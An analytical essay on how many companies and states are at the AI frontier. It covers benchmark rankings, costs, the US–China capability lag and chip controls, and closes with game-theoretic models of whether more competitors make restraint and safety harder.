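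Claude Fable 5.2 led version 5 of the Intelligence Index in mid-November with 65 points. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had just taken second place with 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. The table counts companies at three distances from the leader on three dates. "At least" means the band may also include companies further down the ranking.

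| Date and version | Top score | Within 3 points | Within 5 points | Within 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2026, v4.1 | 60 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 September 2026, v4.1.1 | 66 | 1 | 4 | at least 4 |
| Mid-November 2026, v5 | 65 | 2 | at least 3 | at least 3 |

The September row uses scores from Artificial Analysis (2026), which had Meta at 62 and OpenAI and SpaceXAI at 61. The narrow count fell from three to one because Anthropic released a better model. The count within the five-point band is steadier, at three or four, but the companies in it change. The band included Moonshot in July, Meta and SpaceXAI in September, and Google in November.

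Opus 5.5 took first place on 22 September and scored 59 on version 5. OpenAI and Google had both passed 59 by 17 November, so neither was more than eight weeks behind. A five-point gap on version 5 therefore meant a much shorter lag than a five-point gap on the ECI.

Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic first on 20 October, 13 November and 2 December, with a different company second each time. Meta was second in October with Muse Wonder Full, Google in November with Gemini 4 Carbon, and OpenAI in December with GPT-6.2 Astra. The change from Meta to Google coincided with the move to version 5, so the new tests may explain part of it.

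Version 5 also shows how much the gaps between models depend on the tests. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62. On the new tests, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives Anthropic's model 50, while Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)* gives Meta's 36. The gap grew from four points to 14, although neither company had changed its model. Easy tests show smaller differences between strong models because all of them get most of the answers right. The harder tests may have revealed an existing difference, or they may give more weight to work at which Meta's model was weak. Either way, a claim that a company has reached the frontier may no longer hold after the next revision of the index.

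Mistral is well behind the frontier, although a headline in Artificial Analysis' *Articles* describes its Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, as the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, recorded its score on version 5 of the index as 26, less than half the score of any of the three leaders.

### Entry and exit

Cost was an obstacle for most companies that tried to reach the frontier. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used to train frontier systems grew about fourfold a year over 15 years. Spending grew more slowly, about threefold a year, because chips became cheaper. Google's Gemini Ultra took about $130 million worth of computing power in 2023. At the same rate of spending growth, a comparable effort in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion. Such estimates usually cover only the final training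 run and leave out the experiments a developer also has to pay for to decide which run to do.

Total spending has risen even faster. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of the increase pays for serving many more customers, so it overstates the growth in research costs. A new company would still have to raise much of this money before earning any revenue.

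Several start-ups dropped out of the frontier race in 2024 without going bankrupt. In March Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google DeepMind made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the founders' recognition that costs were rising was an important reason for all three deals. Two and a half years after the Inflection deal, $650 million would have covered Anthropic's computing bill for about six days. Inflection continued to exist, so a register of AI companies would still have listed it, but Microsoft had hired away most of the people who could have built its next frontier model.

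A new company with enough money can also reach the frontier quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 was third on the LMSYS leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete at the frontier. By April 2025 xAI had fallen almost a year behind the frontier, but in July it was one month behind, and in early September 2026, as SpaceXAI, it was level with OpenAI on the Intelligence Index.

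Meta has entered the frontier race twice. Its first Llama model, released in February 2023, was clearly below the frontier. Meta could afford to give it away because its income came from advertising. By September 2024 Meta was fifth on LMSYS. After releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, it went a year without another frontier-class release, and its lag grew to more than 19 months. Meta reorganised its AI work under Meta Superintelligence Labs and returned in April 2026 with Muse Spark. Only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had better models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Meta kept the weights to itself for the first time.

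Meta's new laboratory then released an improved version each month from July to September, scoring 53, 57 and 62 on a common scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Meta gained 260 rating points between the July and August versions on GDPval-AA, a test built from professional tasks. By October, Meta was second only to Anthropic.

Google fell behind while Meta was climbing. It had planned to ship Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but was still testing it in early September, when its best public model was tenth on the Intelligence Index. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that many people in the industry doubted Google could still catch up. Google released Gemini 4 Argon later in September and returned to the top three. Meta and Google are both large companies that looked like former frontier developers for months, kept their computing power, and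 then returned to the frontier.

Departing employees are another source of new players. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, report that Jeff Dean, who co-founded Google Brain, left Google in August 2026 to start a laboratory called Discovery Loop with three other senior researchers. Anthropic also began with a group that left OpenAI. Few people have this kind of experience, and Korinek and Vipra note that entrants often have to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders. Experienced staff do not replace computing power, though. Thinking Machines, another young laboratory, released a small model in November 2026 that scored 20 on version 5.

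### Whether costs lead to monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Building a frontier model is expensive, but answering one more request with it is cheap. The same model can write software, summarise contracts and plan holidays, so customers with different needs can share the cost of building it. The more customers there are, the less each has to pay. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the rising cost of frontier models increasingly pushes the market towards natural monopoly.

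Let *G* be what all customers together pay in a year beyond the cost of serving them, and let *F* be each company's yearly cost of staying at the frontier. If *n* companies share the market equally, each earns *G*/*n* and has to pay *F*, so the market supports at most *G*/*F* companies. With *G* at $60 billion and *F* at $10 billion, there is room for six. If *F* then quadruples while *G* triples, the ratio falls to 4.5 and two of the six have to leave. If *G* also quadruples, all six can stay. Korinek and Vipra consider it an open question whether *G* or *F* will grow faster.

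Price competition makes *G* smaller. In 2024 the leading models were such close substitutes that, according to many observers, their prices barely covered the cost of running them. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which companies selling the same thing undercut each other until nobody earns a margin. Customers benefit in the short run, but a company with no margin can't pay for its next model out of sales. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of digital platforms such as search engines and social networks, when many entrants lost money for years before one or a few took over.

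They also worry about a feedback loop. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the company with the best internal model may improve fastest and keep widening its lead. The loop takes hold only if further progress doesn't get harder as fast as better models speed it up. If it did take hold, the number of players would fall to one, even in a market large enough to support ten.

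Several things count against the prediction of monopoly. The platform comparison is imperfect, because a person who uses a chatbot gains little from other people using the same one. User data helps improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that this can favour a trailing company if each additional batch of data is worth less than the one before. The calculation above also assumes that a company must cover its costs with revenue from its models. But Google and Meta can use advertising revenue, SpaceX has other businesses, and investors have funded OpenAI and Anthropic because they expect much larger profits later.

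The Chinese developers are the hardest case for the theory that costs alone determine who can compete. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, yet Moonshot ranked third on the Intelligence Index in July 2026. Following costs less than leading, partly because a follower can learn from the leader's outputs. Small models have also improved. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored one point below a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion (Willison 2026, *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*).

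Two years after Korinek and Vipra wrote, the market had not tipped. At least seven companies had been within five points of the top of the Intelligence Index at some time in 2026, and second place kept moving between large companies. Rising costs seem to have selected for companies with another source of money, which could fall behind and try again. Start-ups without a rich owner or backer sold out or stayed far behind. This pattern makes a field of three to six companies more likely to last than a field of fourteen, and it gives little support to the idea that restraint will soon depend on one company. It is weaker evidence against the feedback loop, which would show first in models that the public can't use.

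### What public scores miss

Some of the strongest models never appear in these rankings. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that outsiders could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public alongside Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was also hard to measure, because its safety filters sent some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, including about 8 per cent of the tasks in the Intelligence Index. Other evaluators had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure.

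A count of frontier companies based on released models can be too high or too low. It is too high if the leader keeps its best system for internal use, because the leader is then further ahead than the scores indicate and fewer companies are near the real frontier. It is too low if a company that seems to be trailing has a finished model in testing. Google may have been in that position in early September 2026, four weeks before it returned to the top three. The internal model is often the one that matters for restraint, because a company can use it to speed up its own research without selling it.

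Tuning models to the tests can distort this index, as it can the ECI. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis keeps the questions secret for some of its tests, including one of 657 office tasks. Muse Spark 1.3's steep fall on version 5 could be a result of tuning, but Meta's model could also be weaker at difficult problems.

A single score also hides what each company is good at. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Anthropic had 1866 points, Meta 1857 and Moonshot 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the three were level. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at building interactive 3D scenes and on a test of scientific research, but it was no better at coding than GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis describes the index as mainly English text, so it is a poor measure of a developer whose strength is in Chinese, speech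 or images.

The skill that makes a model dangerous may be one of these specialities. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber capabilities. It matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. An agreement meant to delay AI-assisted hacking by a year would therefore have to account for Z.ai, regardless of its general ranking.

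## States in the race

Z.ai is a Chinese company, so an agreement that covered it would probably have to go through Beijing. Companies build the models, but governments sign treaties and can order companies to comply, which is why people often count states rather than companies when they argue publicly about AI. Some see one state in the race, others two, and others many.

### One state ahead

Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. American companies are even further ahead in resources. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. If each country is one player, their shares of this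 computing power are 16/17 and 1/17, and the effective number of states is 1.1.

Private investment gives the same effective number. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. Stanford's researchers warn that the Chinese figure is probably too low, because private databases miss the government's investments through state funds. Even if the true figure were four times as high, the effective number would rise only to 1.3.

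Britain shares part of the American record, because Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, under both countries. Britain could regulate the researchers who work there, but an American company owns the laboratory and supplies its chips. Google DeepMind has also held the top score only briefly.

It is therefore fair to say that only one state, the United States, has set the pace. But whether it could slow down without being overtaken depends on how close the next state is.

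### How far behind China is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. It still gave those figures at the end of November 2026. For example, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek each released a model between September and December 2025 that scored about 145. OpenAI had reached 146.8 with o3 that April, and Google DeepMind reached 154.0 in November.

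Stanford's AI Index for 2026, by contrast, said that "the US-China AI model performance gap has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). It put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March 2026, based on scores from Arena, the user-preference leaderboard formerly called LMSYS. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the lower score.

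This percentage has no useful meaning, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6 per cent, and if it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4 per cent. Users would prefer each model exactly as often as before. The ECI also has an arbitrary zero, and so does the scale that CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. Applying Stanford's arithmetic to all three gives these results:

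| Scale and date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap as a share of the lower score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | not given |
| ECI, September 2026 | 162.5 | about 157 | 3.3% | 4–5 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | 1,260 | 800 | 57.5% | about 8 months |

The percentages in the last two rows differ by a factor of 17, while the lags differ by less than a factor of two. Months are the better unit because a lag of zero means two countries are level, and a lag of 14 months is twice as long as a lag of seven.

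Arena's 39-point gap means that users would prefer Claude's answer about 56 per cent of the time, by the rating formula in the previous section. That advantage is small but real, and it applies to everyday requests, which both models handle well. Bloomberg Businessweek found something similar when it asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that most of the sites worked perfectly. The models differed much more in price, from $4.08 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max to $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

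OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model differ more on harder tasks. They scored 100 and 97 per cent on a well-known mathematics contest, but 78 and 44 per cent on an unpublished test that requires models to rewrite software in another programming language. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 12.5. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. Epoch AI leaves preference ratings like Arena's out of the ECI because its method needs test scores between 0 and 1, so the seven-month and 2.7 per cent figures come from separate evidence.

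The Next Web compares the 2.7 per cent with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in scores on standard tests, and the newer one is a ratio of two ratings, so comparing them can't show how fast China caught up.

### What the lag in months leaves out

Measuring the lag in months has problems too, because the result can differ several times over depending on the index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, when it was announced in July 2026, was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on an estimated ECI. At that time, tests of AI agents and short coding problems made up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was strong in both.

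The five-month lag measures how long ago American models were at China's present level. China will take longer than that to reach the present American level if the leader has recently jumped ahead. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it, with a 90 per cent band of about nine to 14 months. The estimate assumes that Chinese models keep improving along a straight line, and it uses an estimated score for Mythos Preview. It also uses a score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, nearly two points below Moonshot's score in Epoch AI's September data, so the true gap could be a month or so shorter.

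Comparing release dates also understates the American lead, because Chinese companies seem to release their best models sooner after finishing them than American companies do. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, though the figure is the author's personal estimate.

Epoch AI reports that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But their average gap is eight points, which would usually represent nearly seven months of progress. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. A model that has just passed the previous record has a short lag even if the new record is far above it.

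By late autumn, the American lead appeared to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put Anthropic at 65 on the Intelligence Index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. In July the two companies had been three points apart, though some of the change is due to new tests that Artificial Analysis introduced in between. Tom's Hardware also expects the lag to reach nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy, but it gives no calculation for that number. Stanford's index, which is published once a year, still showed 2.7 per cent.

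About seven months remains a reasonable estimate of the lag, and most recent measurements fall between four and nine months. The seven-month estimate is also consistent with the six to nine months that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, gave in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

### Disputes over the American figures

CAISI, which compares American companies with Chinese ones, is part of the US government, and The Decoder suspects it of having a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the American lead widening, whereas Artificial Analysis's index showed a fairly steady gap.

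In CAISI's favour, it chose its tests before seeing the results, and its eight-month estimate is close to Epoch AI's independent estimate of seven. The tests DeepSeek chose made its model look only about two months behind. But CAISI also gave hacking a fifth of the total weight, and Chinese models do badly at it. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on a set of hacking tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

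Even that large difference need not mean a long delay, because a few months can open a wide percentage gap when test scores are climbing quickly. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Britain's AI Security Institute found that in overall performance, leading Chinese open-weight models were about as good as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reports, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

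Chinese commentators object less to the measurements than to how Americans use them. The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, collected their views in September 2026 after several heads of American AI companies called for slower progress. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who thinks American companies want a slowdown because Chinese models are catching up. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. The article cites Stanford's 2.7 per cent figure as evidence that the Americans have reason to be anxious.

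Ma's suspicion has some basis. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, combined his call for a slowdown with calls for tighter limits on chip exports to China. But China lags whatever the American motives are, and the Global Times picked the measure that made the lag look smallest. Some Americans are just as selective with their own figures. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks arguing that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". The same lead could support the opposite conclusion, that the United States has several months to use for safety work.

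### The middle powers

France has the strongest claim to third place. Artificial Analysis called Mistral Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China when it came out in October 2026. If that is right, it was better than every model from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Japan, India and Canada, and every British model except Google DeepMind's. On the ECI, Mistral was 17 to 21 months behind the frontier in September. Two states were therefore within 12 months of the frontier, and at least three were within 24 months.

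These countries also have much less computing power. Britain's Isambard-AI and Japan's ABCI 3.0, two of their largest public AI computers, have about 5,400 and 6,100 H100-equivalents. Each is about a third of one per cent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Mistral announced a data centre with 18,000 newer Nvidia chips, equivalent to perhaps 45,000 H100s. India's government had gathered about 38,000 chips of various kinds for researchers and companies by 2025. Canada, home of the language-model company Cohere, set aside two billion Canadian dollars for computing power in 2024, which would pay for about two weeks of Anthropic's computing at its rate in late 2026.

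South Korea and the Emirates have larger plans. Nvidia promised in October 2025 to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 of its latest chips. These would have the computing power of roughly 600,000 H100s, nearly as much as SpaceXAI had at the end of that year. But the government and four large corporate groups are to share them, and some of the chips will run factories rather than train language models.

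Computing power is hard to assign to a state, as the United Arab Emirates shows. The Emirati company G42 is building a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI, an American company, is to use part of it. Exporting the chips from the United States requires a licence from the US government. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that owns them and doesn't track where they are. Counting chips by location would make the Emirates a much bigger player than counting them by who trains models there or who can stop the supply.

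### States that control chip inputs

Some states can slow the race without a competitive model of their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea produce most of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and Japanese companies dominate the markets for several chemicals and tools used in chipmaking.

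A state that is the only source of an input can cut off other countries' supply by itself. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and no other country could supply one. If several states make competing versions of an input, they all have to refuse to sell it. American, Japanese and Dutch companies all sell other advanced chipmaking equipment, so the United States asked Japan and the Netherlands to join its export controls, and both introduced their own in 2023. If either government had declined, China could have bought more from that country's companies.

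These controls have a visible effect. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform two quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 50 quadrillion. China would need about 25 of Huawei's chips to match one of Nvidia's by this measure.

Withholding inputs restricts the supply of new chips, but developers can keep training on those they already have. It is therefore better suited to limiting a country's capacity over several years than to enforcing a six-month pause. The states that supply these inputs also aren't entirely free to withhold them as they like. ASML's machines contain American components, so Washington has a say in where they go, and Taiwan depends on American support for its defence. For most purposes, these governments are pivotal to denying someone chips, but much less so to an agreement between those who already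 have them.

Countries that host data centres have a similar power. Chinese companies have rented advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules in 2026, Z.ai reportedly had to postpone releases.

### The view from outside

An opinion article in The Brussels Times places Europe in an "N-2" group of large economies far behind the United States and China, and criticizes Europe's lack of a seat when the two discuss AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, and eight EU member states backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. Neither her endorsement nor the call had any apparent effect on the talks between Trump and Xi Jinping that month.

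The complaint is about both influence and safety. Europeans would suffer from an AI disaster wherever it began, and the EU already has rules on testing models and reporting incidents. Still, the article describes rules without leverage as "a customs regime for other people's technology". That may understate Europe's position, because the article omits ASML, which is based in the Netherlands, an EU member.

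In July 2026, China founded its own forum for other countries, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which focuses on open-source models and developing countries. Members gain a voice and access to good models, but no obvious power over what either leading state builds.

### When a state counts as one player

The number of players in the race depends on whether you count states or companies, because the companies are inside the states. As in the section on counting, a group is one player if someone can decide for all of it. If the US government is able and willing to make its five leading developers hold back, an agreement needs only one American signature. Otherwise, all five developers need to sign.

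80,000 Hours counts six leading AI companies in China, so the number of players could be any of these:

| | Beijing binds its six companies | Beijing does not |
|---|---|---|
| Washington binds its five companies | 2 | 7 |
| Washington does not | 6 | 11 |

The US government has shown some ability to restrain its AI companies but little desire to do so. In June 2026 the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which suggests that it can influence what reaches the public. That doesn't give it control over training, because a company could keep improving a model that it isn't allowed to sell. The United States might therefore count as one player in an agreement on releases but as five in an agreement on training. In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium and said that AI companies could regulate themselves.

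The Brussels Times expects Chinese companies to follow their government but thinks American companies might not. Beijing has overruled large technology companies before. It stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares in 2020, days before trading was due to begin, and since 2023 it has required developers to register chatbots before offering them to the public. Both decisions concerned business inside China, which officials can see. They would find it harder to supervise training on chips that a company rents abroad, and they can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. China is probably closer to being one player than the United States is, but the evidence comes from cases where the government could exert control more easily.

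Counting states instead of companies can also change who appears willing to slow down. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta resisted it. Four of these five American companies therefore said they favoured restraint, but a count of states treats the United States as a single player, which opposed restraint.

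## How more players change the danger in models and experiments

The number of players in the race matters for safety only if it changes how they behave. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models, laboratory experiments and, in 2026, language models playing a simulated race. Most results suggest that extra players make restraint harder, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what the players know about each other and how alike they are.

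### A race in which teams choose their own safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

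A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The width of the range, µ, determines how far a team can catch up by skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution raises its score by 1. That would bring the weakest possible team level with the strongest if µ is 1, but would close only a quarter of the gap if µ is 4.

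Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds a risk ε of spoiling a race it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The gain and the cost balance when

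*s* = µ / (*en*)

or, if that exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Extra teams make everyone less careful because a team that will probably lose has little to lose from a disaster of its own making. Enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as five with an enmity of 1.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses

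*s* = *c* / (*e*(*n* − 1) + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks, though the strongest still wins. Adding teams now has two opposite effects. Every team takes more risk than a team of the same capability would have taken with fewer rivals. But the best of many teams is likely to be very capable, and capable teams are the careful ones.

When everyone's capability is public, only the two best teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To win, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so its AI would succeed with a probability of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up has no reason to overtake it, which is where these two amounts are equal:

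*s* = Δ / *e*

again up to a maximum of 1. For a given enmity, the leader's safety therefore depends only on its gap to the runner-up. The number of teams matters only because it affects how wide that gap is likely to be.

If *n* teams' capabilities fall at random on a range of width µ, they divide it into *n* + 1 pieces with the same average length, µ/(*n* + 1). The gap between the top two teams is one of these pieces, so it averages a third of the range with two teams, a sixth with five and an eleventh with ten.

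When µ and *e* are both 1, the average probability of disaster is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), which is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 with three, 83 with five and 91 with ten. The third team adds eight percentage points to the probability, and the tenth adds less than one. The next table applies the model's formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
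| No capabilities | 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| All capabilities | 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| No capabilities | 4 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 4 | 5% | 4% | 34% |
| All capabilities | 4 | 12% | 27% | 44% |

Ignorance is the safest condition throughout, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They also noticed the exception in the fifth row, where five teams are slightly safer than two. More teams make the race safer only when it is already fairly safe, and only up to a point. At that row's enmity, the reversal begins at a µ of about 3.8, where the probability of disaster is only about 5 per cent. At a µ of 4, the probability falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to about 3 per cent with three or four, then rises to 6 per cent with six and 34 per cent with ten.

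Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Under their formula for public capabilities, the effect on danger depends heavily on which teams do. If the fourth and fifth of five teams merge without overtaking either of the top two, the leader's gap to the runner-up stays the same and so does the danger. If the top two merge and keep the leader's capability, their nearest rival is the former third team, and the expected gap doubles from a sixth of the capability range to a third. This is the same expected gap as in a two-team race, even though four teams remain.

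An extra team in this model also brings extra talent to the field, so the danger could come from either the talent or the competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) holds the industry's total resources fixed, divides them among more firms, and finds that this fragmentation still shifts resources towards speed.

### Trust in larger groups

Unlike Armstrong's teams, which gain by cutting corners, players in an assurance game would hold back if they were confident that the others would too. Suppose again that a single racer spoils the outcome for everybody and that each rival holds back independently, now with probability *p*. If a player needs at least a 50 per cent chance that all its *n* − 1 rivals will hold back, it will hold back only if *p*ⁿ⁻¹ is at least 0.5.

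Restraint can also fail when nobody is afraid or greedy. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described one such problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which *n* people with the same good intentions each judge whether an action would be beneficial, and any one of them can take it alone. If each has a probability *q* of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table compares this probability with the trust an assurance game requires.

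| Players | *p* needed for a 50% chance that all rivals hold back | Chance that someone goes ahead if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 65% |

The two problems make each other worse. A developer that knows its rivals sometimes misjudge risks has a reason to trust them less, even if it thinks well of their motives. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but the curse also applies when other developers can. If any developer past a certain capability could cause a disaster, each additional one would add another chance of a mistake.

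In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment that tested trust of this kind. They put students in groups of 14 to 16 and asked each to choose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest level anyone in the group chose, minus 10 cents times their own level. Everyone earned $1.30 if they all chose 7 and 70 cents if they all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

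These payoffs happen to match the 50 per cent rule. If players consider only 7 and 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile when there is at least an even chance that everybody else will choose it too. In a group of 15, a player would therefore need to be about 95 per cent sure that each of the other 14 will choose 7.

Like most groups of strangers, these students didn't have that much confidence. Roughly a third of them began at 7, but the lowest effort in every group fell to 1, and by the tenth and last round about 72 per cent of students were choosing 1. When Van Huyck and his colleagues later put students in pairs that stayed together, most pairs reached 7. Pairs that changed partners each round showed no such clear movement, so the students needed time with the same partner as well as a small group.

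Nobody in this game could gain by undercutting the rest. The large groups failed because their members did not trust each other to choose 7. In an AI race, companies also have a reward for getting ahead. But in 2006 the economist Roberto Weber reported that some groups of twelve kept their effort higher if they had started as pairs and grown slowly, with newcomers able to see how the group had played before. A restraint agreement that starts with two companies and admits others later might benefit in the same way, though an experiment in which students risked a few cents is weak evidence about companies with billions at stake.

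### Restraint over repeated rounds

Developers meet again and again, so they can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Suppose *n* equal firms share a prize *V* in every round as long as all of them hold back. A firm that races alone takes the whole prize once. The others then race too, and from then on nobody makes a profit. Let δ be what a dollar in the next round is worth today, allowing for the chance that there will be no next round. Holding back is worth *V*/*n* divided by 1 − δ, and racing is worth *V*, so restraint pays when

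δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

To keep cooperating, the firms need a patience of at least 0.50 if there are two of them, 0.80 if there are five and 0.90 if there are ten. Each firm's share of the benefits of cooperation shrinks as firms are added, but the payoff for defecting stays the same.

The length of a round matters as much as the number of firms, because it determines how long a firm can profit from cheating before the others respond. If firms value next year's profit at 70 per cent of this year's and need a year to discover cheating, δ is 0.7, and restraint can hold among three firms but not four. If the same firms need only a month, δ is about 0.97, and restraint can hold among up to 34. Good monitoring could therefore make up for a large number of players. But this assumes that there is a next round. If the first firm to break away could win the race for good, the others could not punish it, and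 restraint would fail even between two very patient firms.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh add a shared danger to a repeated game between two firms. At every moment each firm chooses a speed, from a pause to full racing, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Once the more capable firm's capability exceeds what safety measures can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises the results: perpetual racing can be sustained when the risk is low but not when it is high, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

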